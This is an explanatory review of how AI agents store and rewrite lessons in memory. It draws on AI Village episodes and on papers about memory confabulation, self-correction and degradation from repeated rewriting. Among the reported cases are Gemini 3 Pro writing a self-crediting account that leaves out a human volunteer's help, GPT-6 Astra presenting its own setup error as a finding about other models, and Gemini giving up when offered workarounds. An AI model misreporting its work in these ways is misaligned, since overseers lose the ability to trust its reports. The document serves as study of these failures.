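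In December 2025 Binksmith told the agents that their problems were mainly user error. Gemini recorded this as "The Day 252 Operational Reset: The Great Misinterpretation" and reclassified the failures it had named as "flawed constructs born from my own mistakes". Although this written correction was complete, Gemini again reported "game-breaking bugs" during a later chess tournament, and it quit when the staff suggested workarounds.

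Gemini 3 Pro, a newer model in the Village, handled a similar correction differently. It asked for a human volunteer to reproduce the bugs, and the volunteer couldn't. Gemini 3 Pro then recorded that it had disproved the bugs through its own testing, and left out Binksmith's intervention. This left it with a correct belief about the software but a false one about how it had reached that belief. An agent with that memory would have too much confidence in its own checking.

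The organizers have made mistakes as well. Tekofsky describes a dispute over a file that neither the agents nor the organizers could find. The organizers concluded that the agents had hallucinated it, while the agents suspected the organizers of gaslighting them. The file did exist, but OpenAI's o3 had forgotten to name it. Kozobarich describes what seems to be the same dispute and treats the file as a hallucination. If human corrections always overrode an agent's memory, the agents would have stored the false claim that the file didn't exist.

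### What changed Gemini's mind

Gemini had earlier blamed bugs for its problems, but by June 2026 it believed it had an enemy. AI Village's *Saving Gemini* quotes a manifesto in which Gemini claimed proof of a "hostile, intelligent adversary operating through the system". Even when a web search for firewall tools worked, Gemini inferred that the adversary was filtering by keyword and that a specific enough query could get past it.

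On June 22 the organizers asked all the other agents to help. AI Digest's *Help Gemini 2.5 Pro!* (2026), a summary written by a Claude model, describes how the agents persuaded Gemini to run two tests before it changed the firewall. One used curl, a program that fetches web pages, and the other simulated installing software from the internet. A network blockade would have made both fail, but both succeeded. Gemini wrote that the results disproved its hypothesis and that it was "formally retracting" its theory of an adversary.

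The tests probably mattered, because they gave a clear result that the theory couldn't easily explain. But about fifteen agents were also telling Gemini that it was wrong, and several suggested games or tried to calm it down. A model inclined to agree might have retracted the theory without any test. *Saving Gemini* reports that the breakthrough came nine minutes after the intervention began, which is too short a time to separate the two influences.

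The retraction was in Gemini's memory at the end of the day and a week later. Gemini also started accepting the Village's goals again, though it was no better at achieving them. In the organizers' words, "Instead of everything being a delusion, everything is now a bug." However, AI Digest wrote in its November summary that the retraction "didn't hold for long". That month, Gemini twice panicked that all its code repositories had vanished, but it had misread the output of a command. It also reported that a website's search and filters were "completely broken", then admitted that its testing had been flawed.

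These accounts are compatible if Gemini had a specific belief in an adversary and a more general habit of blaming a tool before checking it. The intervention removed the belief, at least for a while, but the habit lasted through at least three corrections in 17 months.

### The agents redesign their memories

On May 25, 2026, the organizers gave the agents a day to improve how they used their memories. The agents couldn't change the memory procedure, but they could reorganize their notes and set up storage elsewhere. According to AI Digest's *Improve your memory!* (2026), also summarized by a Claude model, most of them kept a short text in the Village memory that pointed to a larger archive on GitHub. Claude Opus 4.5 cut its internal memory from about 7,000 words to 500, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 18,000 to 823.

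The agents may have copied each other, since they shared chat rooms, or read the same advice, since the organizers had told them to research the state of the art. The summary, however, says they converged independently.

Claude Opus 4.7 concluded that "rules in memory don't run themselves" after it sent duplicate feedback. Its memory had contained a rule to check whether it had already sent a message, but it never carried out the check. GPT-5.5 responded with a script that blocked duplicate messages and required a short form before each new one. The script enforces the rule whenever the agent sends messages through it, without relying on the model to act on the rule at the right moment. Opus 4.7 also separated its principles into seven rules to read every session and a file of the failures behind them to open when needed. This saves space, but the agent usually sees a rule without the evidence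 for it.

Gemini 3.1 Pro tested how far an agent could shorten its memory by trying to cut about 13,500 characters to 4,000. The program rejected the result because a rewrite must contain at least 7,500 characters when the memory has exceeded its maximum length. This minimum protects against sudden forgetting, but it also makes it harder for an agent to discard a long, mistaken account of itself in one step.

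None of these designs checked whether a memory was true. While the other agents were building archives, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported a "Filesystem Write Revocation attack" that was almost certainly an ordinary disk problem.

### Where a self-statement comes from

The Village is much better evidence of what agents write about themselves than of why they write it. It has no control group, and nearly every model runs as a single instance with its own history. The closest thing to a repeat was a second copy of Claude Opus 4.5, which ran in different software for four months. Binksmith reports that the two seemed about equally competent, but doesn't compare their beliefs. The organizers also acknowledge that they can publish only a fraction of what happens, and striking episodes are more likely to be published. Gemini's case therefore shows that a false self-model can last for months, but not how often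 this happens.

A statement such as "my computer is broken" could have come from three places:

- **The log.** Gemini's clicks did keep failing, and its terminal did have one real fault.
- **The wording of the prompt.** The Village asks agents for everything they want to remember, not for the cause of each failure. Its prompt also includes a help-desk address, which may encourage agents to look for faults to report.
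- **Habits from training.** Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro both wrote dramatic accounts of obstruction, while the Claude models mostly did so after exposure to theirs.

The similarity between the two Geminis is only weak evidence that training is the cause, because they shared a chat and the organizers give Gemini models extra instructions about clicking after their earlier mistakes. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) offers better evidence that models have their own habits when writing memories. It compared two Google models in the same environment. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote an average of 3.86 lines per memory entry, often with explicit plans, while Gemma wrote 1.08, mostly describing the current state. Words about past attempts, such as "tried" or "failed", appeared in fewer than a tenth of either model's entries. These findings concern the form of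 the notes, so a habit of blaming tools would need a separate test.

An experiment could separate the three sources by changing one at a time:

| What changes | What stays the same | What a different self-statement would indicate |
|---|---|---|
| The log, replaced with another agent's | Model and prompt | The statement depends on the log |
| The prompt, from "What went wrong?" to "What caused each result?" | Model and log | The statement depends on the wording |
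| The model | Log and prompt | The statement depends on the model's training |

It would also be useful to test models with a blank or irrelevant log. If a model still writes "I am thorough" after reading one, that log can't be the source of the claim. The sources may also interact. For example, one model might attribute problems to its tools only when the prompt includes a question about obstacles. Researchers would therefore need to test combinations of sources and repeat each test several times.

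The Village has released more than a year of transcripts, so someone could give Gemini's records to a Claude model and see whether it also concludes that the computer is broken. They would have to remove Gemini's thoughts first, because otherwise Claude would read Gemini's explanation along with the events, and agreement would prove little. Even a statement that clearly comes from the log can be false, because the log may omit the cause, as with the faulty date library.

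*Is this machine playing?* (2026) shows how to test whether a stored statement affects behavior. Its agents learned to build in a simulated world and kept notes. One had recorded that blocks wouldn't stack reliably when placed, so it had to throw them. The researchers removed this belief from the notes of an otherwise identical copy, and the copy built a taller tower than the original. Other agents had recorded different false beliefs or none, which suggests that the beliefs came more from individual experience or chance than from a habit all the agents shared. Nobody has reported the same test on Gemini's memory.

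### Beliefs about being tested or watched

No study appears to have examined whether distilled memories contain beliefs about being tested or monitored. Existing work looks at what models write during a task. In *Trilemma* (2026), which studies how agents choose between honesty, confidentiality and finishing the task, judges label test awareness from the agent's reasoning alone. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) searched the responses and reasoning summaries from 1,680 runs.

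Whether agents store suspicions about their situation matters because a stored suspicion would return in every later session. The Village provides only anecdotal evidence. Kozobarich and Horwitz report that Gemini 3 Pro suspected it was in a test and thought it was living in a "simulated 2025", but they don't establish that its memory preserved these suspicions.

A study of stored notes couldn't rely on keywords alone. In *Instrumental Choices*, most matches for broad terms such as "supervisor" and "monitoring" referred to ordinary parts of the task. Researchers would also have to check whether a belief recorded in the notes was true. Village agents are under observation, so "people are watching what I do" would be accurate.

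### Is stored text a self-model at all?

Researchers disagree about whether notes like Gemini's amount to a model of a self. In *Functional Selves and AI Welfare*, Yoshizawa and Kanai (2026) define a functional self by how four components work together: treating some contents as one's own, remembering one's past, having a self-model and beliefs, and having goals and evaluations. They leave open whether such a system is conscious. The components can be spread across the model's weights, its current context and its external memory. On this view, Gemini's self includes both its memory file and the tendency in its weights to read that file in a certain way. Moving the file to another model would preserve its contents but might change their effect.

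Their criterion is causal. A component counts only if changing it alters later decisions in a systematic way, beyond a change in style or a general loss of ability. If an agent describes itself as liking chocolate but never chooses it, the description is only a report. They propose several tests, though they have no results yet:

- Attribute the same past event to the agent in one version and to another agent in the other. If the agent treats its history as its own, only decisions that depend on that history should change.
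- Edit one statement in the self-description, then see whether the agent accepts different tasks.
- Remove a commitment, then give the agent a choice in which keeping it would have been costly.

Liu (2026), in *Self-Emergence Agent Architecture*, takes a stricter view. Liu argues that agents like Reflexion can "summarize a lesson" but cannot change who they are, because a stored summary leaves their underlying dispositions as they were. The proposed alternative represents a disposition as a table of probabilities, P, for moving between states such as calm, alert, impulsive and pessimistic. Each reflection, R, changes the table:

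Pₜ₊₁ = Normalize(Pₜ + η · Δ(Rₜ))

Here Δ turns the reflection into a direction of change, η sets the size of the change, and normalizing makes each row of probabilities add up to 1. In simulations with groups of five agents that started out identical, the agents' probability tables diverged to an average distance of 1.91 over 600 steps. The distance stayed at exactly 0 in the control group, which recorded reflections but never applied them.

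That zero was guaranteed because the simulation had no language model to read the control group's recorded reflections, and the program never updated that group's tables. The result shows that Liu's update rule can produce different characters, but not that text has no such effect on an agent that reads it. Liu later interviewed the agents through DeepSeek-Chat, and those with edited tables described themselves more distinctively. But the prompt included each agent's numerical profile, so the model had different profiles to describe.

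Liu's table also sits outside the language model's weights. In the full design, the program puts both the current state and a written self-model in the language model's prompt. If "impulsive" counts as part of a disposition when it comes from a table, it seems it should also count when it comes from a stored sentence.

Liu has a point if "disposition" refers to the model alone, since writing a note doesn't retrain it. Gemini's habit of blaming tools outlasted several corrections in its memory, as one would expect if the habit came from its weights. But if the term covers the whole agent, stored text can matter. Tekofsky observed that a discouraged Gemini would give up on reading its email, while a Gemini that saw itself as a plucky hero fighting bugs would keep trying. Researchers could test how much of that difference came from the text by running the same model on the same inbox with each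 version of the memory, then deleting the self-description and checking whether the difference disappeared.

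## When the agent misdiagnoses itself and keeps believing it

Gemini 2.5 Pro kept blaming its tools through at least three corrections. Other agents in the Village stopped attempting some tasks after reading its bug reports, so they couldn't find out whether those tasks were possible. Du calls this self-reinforcing error and considers it the central risk of reflective memory. In Du's example, an agent wrongly concludes that a web service always returns errors with a certain setting. It then avoids that setting, so it never collects the evidence that would overturn the belief.

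### Why pessimistic beliefs last longer

Suppose a service fails on 30% of calls, and 100 agents each call it twice. About nine will see two failures. If they store "this service never works" and stop calling it, they will keep that belief indefinitely. Another 49 or so will see two successes. If they store "this service always works", they will go on calling it, and about 97% of them will see a failure within the next ten calls.

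Both groups generalized from two calls, but only the optimists later collect evidence that they were wrong. An agent's memory should therefore accumulate false statements about what doesn't work, even if the model has no bias toward pessimism.

Linking reflections to their evidence would not have stopped the nine pessimists, since each could cite two real failures. Du acknowledges that cited evidence may be unrepresentative, and also suggests giving reflections confidence scores and expiry dates and comparing them with other memories.

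An agent can also keep a false belief when the evidence against it is in the prompt on every attempt. Avoidance can't explain that.

### Memory confabulation

In *Honest Lying*, Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026) call this second problem memory confabulation. The agent writes a false account into its memory and keeps acting on it despite contrary evidence in front of it. They took the word from psychology, where it describes people who mistake something they made up for something they observed. Unlike a hallucination, which may be a single false sentence in one output, a confabulated memory comes back on each later attempt and influences both the agent's actions and its next reflection.

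Dixit and colleagues looked for persistent misdiagnoses in published logs of Reflexion, in which GPT-3.5 Turbo had up to 15 attempts at each of 134 household tasks in ALFWorld. ALFWorld gives the correct task description at the start of every attempt, so the agent could always have noticed when its memory described a different task.

### The repetition rate

To find agents that were stuck on one diagnosis, Dixit and colleagues defined the Reflection Repetition Rate, or RRR:

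RRR = (reflections after the first that closely match an earlier one) / (all reflections after the first)

A reflection is a near-copy if a standard text-comparison function rates its similarity to an earlier reflection at 0.85 or higher, where 1 means identical. For example, an agent might write five reflections in which the second and fifth nearly copy the first, the third is new, and the fourth nearly copies the third. Three of the four reflections after the first are near-copies, a rate of 0.75. Dixit and colleagues call a memory "frozen" when this rate is at least 0.5.

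The rate measures repetition, not error. An agent scores 1 if it repeats correct advice word for word and 0 if it invents a new false explanation each time. The function also compares characters and ignores meaning. If an agent changes only "tomato" to "mug" in a 200-character reflection, the new version counts as a near-copy, even though that word may be the correction the agent needed. The measure is mainly useful for finding suspicious logs without new runs, and someone still has to check the claims in the reflections.

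### The mug that became a tomato

The agent needed at least one reflection on 50 of the 134 tasks, and its memory was frozen on 16 of those 50. Those 16 tasks took an average of 7.6 attempts, compared with 1.5 for tasks on which the reflections kept changing. Across the 50 tasks, the repetition rate and the number of attempts had a rank correlation of 0.81. Part of this correlation probably comes from how repetition is measured, because an agent that fails more often writes more reflections, and each new one has more earlier ones to match.

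Dixit and colleagues also found that none of the 121 reflections on the 16 frozen tasks named the object its task was about. In one task, the agent had to cool a mug and put it in a coffee machine, but all 14 of its reflections were about a tomato and a microwave. In three other tasks, the agent remembered the right destination but the wrong object.

This count uses a rough definition that treats any reflection omitting the target object as confabulated. That is reasonable for the tomato, but it would also include "I should search the shelves before the cabinets", which could be good advice. Dixit and colleagues point out that a reflection can also name the right object and still be wrong about why the attempt failed.

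A score of exactly zero could also mean that the logs and tasks were paired incorrectly. Dixit and colleagues took each target object from the name of the game's directory, so a mix-up between directories and logs would make every reflection look wrong. They don't describe a check for this.

### Was the memory to blame?

Repetitive reflections could cause failures, or hard tasks could cause both the failures and the repetition. To separate these explanations, Dixit and colleagues reran the 16 frozen tasks and erased the agent's memory before every attempt.

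Without memory, the agent solved two of the 16 tasks in one trial each. Both involved examining an object under a lamp, and with memory they had taken seven and eight trials. The agent did not solve the other 14 in ten attempts. So the test points to memory as the cause of failure in only two cases. Dixit and colleagues conclude that the agent lacked the ability to do the other 14 tasks, whatever its memory contained.

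Even the two clear cases call for some caution. The original agent also had an empty memory on its first attempt at each task and failed both times, so luck probably explains some of the difference. Luck is unlikely to explain all of it, because an agent without memory that had even odds on each attempt would fail seven times in a row less than 1% of the time. But the researchers picked these tasks from a larger set because the logs looked bad, and they compared new runs with old logs instead of running both versions side by side.

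It is also unclear how many of the 16 tasks the original agent solved. The paper counts none as solved, yet it lists between 2 and 14 trials for each task and describes these as the trials needed to solve the task. If the original agent did eventually succeed, its repetitive memory served it better than no memory on most of these tasks, which would seriously weaken the case that frozen memory is harmful.

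### Does more detailed feedback help?

Dixit and colleagues think the underlying problem is feedback that consists only of "pass" or "fail", which leaves the model to fill the gap with a plausible story. They compared frozen rates across several kinds of task:

| Task | Feedback | Tasks with frozen memory |
|---|---|---|
| WebShop, online shopping | Outcome only | 55 of 67 (82%) |
| ALFWorld, household tasks | Outcome only | 16 of 50 (32%) |
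| HumanEval, short Python functions | Results of individual tests | 4 of 23 (17%) |

The order fits their explanation, but the tasks differ in much more than their feedback. With only 23 programming problems, the gap between ALFWorld and HumanEval could easily be chance. The gap between WebShop and HumanEval is too large for that, but shopping and programming may produce different amounts of repetition for other reasons. A better test would give the same agent the same task with two levels of feedback.

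The paper also reports a frozen rate of 46% on HotPotQA's Wikipedia questions, but this number measures something different: the agent never answered 46 of 100 questions correctly in seven trials. The paper then says that agents correct themselves on HumanEval at nearly ten times the HotPotQA rate. This figure appears to come from dividing HumanEval's average repetition rate, 0.59, by the 5.9% of retries on which the HotPotQA agent corrected a wrong answer. The comparison doesn't work because a high repetition rate is not a sign of successful correction.

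The problem in WebShop is milder than in the tomato example. In 121 of 218 frozen reflections, the agent described a symptom, such as having clicked the wrong item, without identifying whether the size, color or price was wrong. Dixit and colleagues call this "symptom confabulation", but the agent's statement is true and only leaves out what it would need to choose a different item.

Detailed feedback didn't always prevent repetition. On one HumanEval problem, the agent had to find the zero of a polynomial by repeatedly narrowing an interval. It had the test results, but in nine reflections it blamed its code for not updating the interval's bounds and never identified the input that made the program loop forever.

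### Supplying the failure in the prompt

Dixit and colleagues tried two ways of keeping the agent closer to the facts. The first was a form with three parts: the exact step that failed and the game's response, the cause in one sentence, and a new plan. The second used a program instead of the model to search the log for failures. The program looked for actions the game had answered with "Nothing happens" and actions the agent had repeated in a loop. It added these to the prompt, with an instruction that the model not invent its own interpretation.

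| Agent on the 16 frozen tasks | Solved within ten attempts | Reflections naming the right object | Average repetition rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo without memory | 2 | none written | none written |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo with the three-part form | 2 | not reported | not reported |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo with extracted failures | 3 | 86% | 0.10 |
| GPT-4o mini with ordinary Reflexion | 2 | 100% | 0.53 |

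When the prompt included extracted failures, 134 of 156 reflections named the right object. The failures may have contributed little to this improvement, because the new prompt also gave the task description after the words "YOUR TASK WAS" and told the model to name exact objects. A model could name the mug by copying it from that line. Testing an agent with the task line but without the extracted failures would have shown how much each contributed.

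The one additional task the agent solved is better evidence for the method. The agent had to examine a mug under a desk lamp, but it kept following a search route that belonged to a different room. Once the prompt included the specific action that had produced "Nothing happens", the agent looked for another lamp and finished the task. Neither the agent without memory nor the one with the three-part form had finished it.

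On HumanEval, the program extracted the failing test and the type of error. The agent solved two of the four frozen problems, the same number as before. It failed one that it had previously solved, which Dixit and colleagues attribute to the structured prompt disrupting an approach that had worked. It also solved one that it had previously failed, but it did so on its first attempt, before it had written any reflections, so that gain can't be credited to the remedy.

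The average repetition rate on these four problems fell from 0.59 to 0.44, but only because two problems now had no reflections and counted as zero. On the other two, the rate rose from 0.50 to 0.75 and from 0.50 to 1.00. More precise evidence made those agents more repetitive, though two problems are too few to generalize from.

GPT-4o mini's results show that an agent can know its task and still be unable to do it. All 142 of its reflections named the right object, but it solved only two tasks and still repeated itself. It also made new kinds of mistakes. On one task, it wrote its reflections as numbered plans and then sent lines of planning text to the game as commands, and the game responded "Nothing happens" at every step for nine consecutive trials. With extracted failures, it got stuck on another task because it sent ordinary English, such as "check shelf 1 for book", which the game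 couldn't interpret.

Both models are several generations behind those of late 2026, and a current model would be much less likely to mistake a mug for a tomato. The experiments still show that removing one false belief from a memory may leave the agent just as unsuccessful. Dixit and colleagues expect worse damage in ExpeL, where rules apply to every task, but they didn't test this. Under ExpeL's voting system, a false rule that had received two favorable votes would need four unfavorable ones before the program deleted it.

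### Can models find their own mistakes?

A reflection loop relies on a model to review its own work. In 2023 Huang and colleagues tested this ability by asking models to find and fix errors in their own reasoning without outside feedback. The models' answers tended to get worse, according to *The Calibration Floor* (2026).

That can happen because a review can spoil correct answers as well as fix wrong ones. If *a* is the share of answers that are right at first, *f* the share of wrong answers that the review fixes, and *s* the share of right answers that it spoils, then the change in accuracy is

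(1 − a) · f − a · s

A model that gets 90% of its answers right and fixes a quarter of its errors gains 2.5 percentage points, but it loses all of that gain if it also spoils 2.8% of its correct answers. The better the model is initially, the more selective its review has to be. Reflexion avoids much of this risk when it has a reliable evaluator, because the agent reviews its work only after a failure. A nightly review of all of an agent's work lacks that protection.

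Some apparent self-correction only changes an answer's format. A model may reach the right answer but write it in a form that the grading program can't read, then write it properly when asked to check its work. *The Calibration Floor* found that these format fixes accounted for most of the apparent self-correction in models with up to 12 billion parameters and, provisionally, in a much larger one.

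*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) divides self-correction into noticing that an answer is wrong, locating the mistake, and fixing it. The evidence reviewed in *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing* (2026) suggests that models find it harder to find errors than to fix them. In a reflection loop, the agent often learns from the environment that it has failed, but it still has to locate the cause. The coding agent, for example, knew that its date tests had failed but not that the library had caused two of the failures.

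Stronger models don't necessarily fix a larger share of their errors. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* found that GPT-3.5 and a Claude model corrected their own mistakes 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger DeepSeek model. The paper's explanation is that stronger models make "deeper" errors. If so, they avoid the easy mistakes and have only hard ones left to fix, so a lower correction rate doesn't mean that they are worse at reviewing their own work.

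### When a second attempt repeats the first error

In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) tested whether a model that explains its error then avoids it. They asked eight models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7, to write new items for the Cognitive Reflection Test. Each item needs an answer that seems obvious but is wrong. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

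Three language models judged each item, and an item failed if any judge found that it broke a rule, such as by copying a published question. The model that wrote the failed item then explained what had gone wrong, wrote itself advice and tried again. The share of valid items rose from 23% to 44%.

Much of this gain seems to come from having another try. Just telling the model to replace the failed items worked about as well as giving it its own keywords or step-by-step instructions. A written explanation worked best overall, but its advantage wasn't statistically significant for six of the eight models individually. Models marketed for reasoning gained no more than the others.

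When a retry failed, it failed in the same way as the original item 85% of the time. But a few kinds of failure were so common that random draws from the same mix would have matched about 75% of the time. Only the remaining gap of 11 percentage points is evidence that models were stuck on their own errors.

In one example, o4-mini proposed a riddle about lily pads that double in area every day. It reasoned that the riddle wasn't part of the Cognitive Reflection Test, though it is one of the test's standard items. On its second attempt, o4-mini proposed the same riddle with the same justification. Both times it mentioned the rule against copying but didn't apply it correctly.

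Human reviewers agreed only moderately with the judges (κ = 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance), so some of the items counted as failures may have been acceptable. Weatherhead and colleagues also studied only one kind of task.

### When the agent can't see the cause

Sometimes an agent can't diagnose itself any better because the program hides the cause from it. In *My AI was lying to itself about remembering things*, Douglas describes Alpha, an agent that was supposed to contribute to open-source software. Alpha used all 80 permitted actions in every working period but produced almost nothing. Its own memory review identified this and called two sessions without any code "a clear failure pattern". Alpha wrote rules against it, then broke them in the next period. At one point it had 37 rules.

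The cause was in the program that ran Alpha. When a conversation exceeded 100,000 characters, the program deleted all but the 20 most recent messages and told Alpha that the earlier ones were now in its observations. But the program wrote observations only when Alpha slept, so those observations didn't exist yet. This happened four or five times in each working period. Alpha lost track of what it had read and started reading the same files again.

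The memory review couldn't have revealed this either. It received only the first 8,000 characters of Alpha's commentary and none of the tool results, so it could record that Alpha had investigated some code but had no independent evidence of what the investigation had achieved. "I read too much and produce too little" correctly described Alpha's behavior, but rules about working harder could not fix the deletions.

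Douglas changed many things at once and wrote the account only a few cycles later, so the account doesn't show which repair helped. The explanation for the forgetting is better supported, because the faulty instruction was in the code.

In *Conversational Hallucination Drift*, Rajeshkanna and Sivadhanushya tested Qwen3-32B on 500 questions about earlier conversations. It sometimes answered falsely even when the correct answer was already in its context window, so supplying the missing information isn't always enough to prevent a false answer. The study didn't test self-criticism, but the failure resembles that of the agent that wrote about a tomato even though the mug was in its prompt.

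### Evidence from current models

Nobody appears to have repeated Dixit and colleagues' analysis on the leading models of late 2026, so the evidence about those models is indirect. Epoch AI, a research group, has tested whether models can do its staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran on other models. GPT-6 Astra set the limit on their output length too low, so 22% of the runs couldn't return any answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the other models' abilities.

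Unlike the coding agent, which blamed itself for a faulty library, this agent blamed others for its own mistake, but both could cite real failures. If GPT-6 Astra had stored its conclusion, the evidence pointers would have led to real runs that returned no answer, and a later session might have had no reason to suspect the limit.

In a follow-up report, Hong (2026) found that none of six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met Epoch's standard for its employees. This result is about the general quality of their work, not how well they explain their own errors. Han, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Cognitive Mapping of Learning by Thinking Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, give a theoretical reason to distrust a model's review of its own work. A model that monitors its own answer may repeat the mistake it made when generating it, whereas perception and other people's objections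 regularly challenge a person's reflections.

*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six frontier models on judging an author's age and compared their explanations of an error with their accuracy and confidence in separate sessions. The explanations sometimes did not match the models' performance. An explanation that sounds like a lesson learned may therefore be a poor guide to what the model will do next time.

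Studies of repeated play offer mixed evidence that agents learn from their experience. *Guo ら* (Fukai, 2026) summarizes an experiment by Yingying Guo and colleagues in which 32 students played 709 matches of three competitive games. Most students gradually moved from grabbing immediate gains to planning ahead, while four kinds of self-improving AI agent made only brief and irregular progress. Guo and colleagues conclude that the agents reflected but failed to turn their reflections into lasting changes in how they played.

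Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that three newer models, Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2, were the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs of a board game. This is strong evidence that language models can learn from practice without retraining. It doesn't show whether they explain their losses correctly, because a player can improve just by remembering which moves worked. The Reflexion agent succeeded in a similar way, by remembering where the desk lamp was.

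## What repeated rewriting does to distilled lessons

Many agents have a model rewrite their lessons after every task or every night, and this can turn a correct lesson into a wrong one. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, studied lessons drawn from good evidence, in most cases either correct solutions or tasks the agent could already do. The memories usually helped at first, but they helped less as the updates continued, and some left the agent worse off than it would have been with no memory.

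### One pass or a stream of updates

Suppose an agent has records of 100 tasks. In one-pass consolidation, the model reads all 100 at once and writes a set of lessons. In streamed consolidation, it reads a few records at a time and revises its earlier lessons at each step. An agent in real use has to stream, since most of its tasks haven't happened yet. Anthropic's dreaming combines the two, because each review covers many sessions together but also starts from an existing memory store.

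Both schedules used the same records, but on ALFWorld's household tasks, streamed memories scored 17 to 38 points lower than one-pass memories. Sorting the records by type of task before distilling them raised scores further. Zhang and colleagues suggest that early lessons anchor later ones, so a small mistake in the first version can affect every later version.

### A stream of puzzles with known rules

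The researchers built ARC-AGI Stream to see what goes wrong inside an update. In each puzzle, the agent sees colored grids before and after a change and writes a program that makes the same change. Each puzzle combines one of six rules for choosing objects, such as "the largest" or "everything inside a frame", with one of seven operations, such as recoloring. The researchers therefore know which puzzles belong together and can tell when a lesson mixes them up.

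The agent has a buffer for solved puzzles and a separate store for written lessons. It can take three actions:

- Retain: keep a solved puzzle as it is.
- Delete: remove an entry.
- Consolidate: turn selected puzzles into a lesson and remove them from the buffer.

In "Force" mode, the agent must consolidate at every round and keeps no solved puzzles between rounds. In "Auto" mode, it chooses among retaining, deleting and consolidating. A third mode allows only retaining and deleting.

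When the model consolidates, it writes out the complete new list of lessons. It can keep an old lesson by citing its number, and the program drops any lesson that the model leaves out. In one documented step, the store held a single lesson about joining two grids side by side. The model consolidated two puzzles about frames, wrote two lessons about frames and didn't cite the old lesson, so the program dropped it, although nothing had contradicted it.

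### Memories that help and then harm

One steep decline came in WebShop, the simulated online shop. The agent used AWM, a method from *Agent Workflow Memory* (2024) in which a model turns past attempts into reusable workflows. Its success rate fell from 0.64 with workflows distilled from 8 examples to 0.20 with workflows distilled from 128, the same as with no memory. Undistilled records of the same attempts stayed useful as their number grew.

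A single bad workflow can cause much of this damage. A WebShop memory built only from examples of perfect purchases contained eight workflows, one of which advised turning to the next page of results until a suitable item appeared, without defining "suitable". When Zhang and colleagues deleted that workflow, GPT-5.4 mini made 14 perfect purchases in 50 instead of 7, and clicked "next page" 181 times instead of 421.

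The paper's best-known result concerns 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory. With a one-pass memory built from the correct solutions, it solved 18. With a streamed memory, it solved 10 after ten rounds, or 53%. (The abstract gives 54% as the share that GPT-5.4 failed, but the results section and the figure give roughly that number as the share it still solved.)

The 100% starting point is probably too high, because a model that solves a puzzle once may fail it on another try. When the researchers repeated the experiment ten times, the one-pass memory averaged 70.0% and the streamed memory 55.8%. One-pass consolidation no longer looked harmless, and streaming was still worse, but by 14 points instead of 42.

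A larger test used 33 puzzles and ten complete runs. GPT-5.4 solved 58.5% on average without memory, 55.1% after one epoch (one pass through the stream) and 38.5% after ten. The researchers had picked puzzles that GPT-5.4 solved in at least half of the runs without memory, so the 58.5% may be inflated. The drop between the first epoch and the tenth doesn't depend on that choice.

The memory also changed which puzzles the agent could solve. After one epoch, the agent failed 11 of the 33 puzzles in all ten runs. Its average was 55.1%, so it must have solved the other 22 about 83% of the time. The lessons apparently made the agent more consistent, which helped it on some puzzles and kept it from solving others. Bai and colleagues similarly attributed Reflexion's mixed results to reflections that committed the agent to one account of its failure.

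Stronger models and more freedom did not prevent the decline. Zhang and colleagues let a general coding agent, OpenCode, inspect, revise and delete its own memories, with each model's reasoning budget at the maximum:

| Model | No memory | Peak | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

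Each score covers 50 puzzles, so GPT-5.5's peak was only one puzzle above its score without memory. Claude Sonnet 5 finished four puzzles above where it started. Because the peak is the best of several checkpoints, some decline afterwards is likely even if scores only fluctuate. GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each lost 11 puzzles, which is harder to explain by chance.

### Sudden collapse

Rewriting can shrink a memory gradually or all at once. In an ALFWorld run, GPT-5 nano had built up 50 lessons totaling about 48,500 characters. At the next step, it merged them into one ten-step procedure of fewer than 2,000 characters, meant to cover every kind of task. The strongest agent that used this memory, running on Qwen3.5-27B, fell from 37 successes in 48 episodes to 24. OpenClaw's rule against removing more than a quarter of the entries at once would have blocked this rewrite.

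*Dynamic Cheatsheet* (Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) introduced a memory that a model rewrites in full after each problem. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of this memory on AppWorld, a benchmark with simulated apps such as email. At step 60, the memory contained 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. One step later, the memory contained 122 tokens and accuracy was 57.1%, below the 63.7% that the agent achieved without memory. Zhang, Hu and colleagues called this "context collapse" and designed their own system, ACE, to avoid it.

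### Three ways a true lesson becomes false

Zhang and colleagues identify three causes of faulty lessons. To see what each might do to an accurate lesson, suppose a review of many sessions in the coding agent's log had produced this one: "This project's date library can return the previous day, and I once swapped day and month."

**Grouping unlike episodes.** One puzzle lesson began correctly by advising the agent to keep only the objects inside a frame. The model then added steps for finding an object of the same shape outside the frame and marking the inner object with its color. Those additions belong to other kinds of puzzle, and no puzzle in the stream combined all these steps. In Auto mode, the model could eventually tell the types apart and kept clean examples of all six, but only after seeing 568 puzzles. Under Force, it often merged different types.

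In the coding agent's memory, the model might merge the date failures with the session that the time limit cut off. The lesson could become "Date conversions make me run out of time, so I should start them early." Both events happened, but they were unrelated.

Repeated rewriting can remove the conditions under which a lesson holds. In ScienceWorld, a set of simulated experiments, one remembered lesson was to use "a lighter, fire source, or oven" to change the state of a substance, which works for boiling water but not for freezing it. In another test, an agent worked through 15 ScienceWorld tasks and kept merging new lessons into one shared memory. It finished 203 points behind an agent that distilled lessons only from the current task. A language model that judged the entries found about five times as many overgeneralized lessons in the shared memory.

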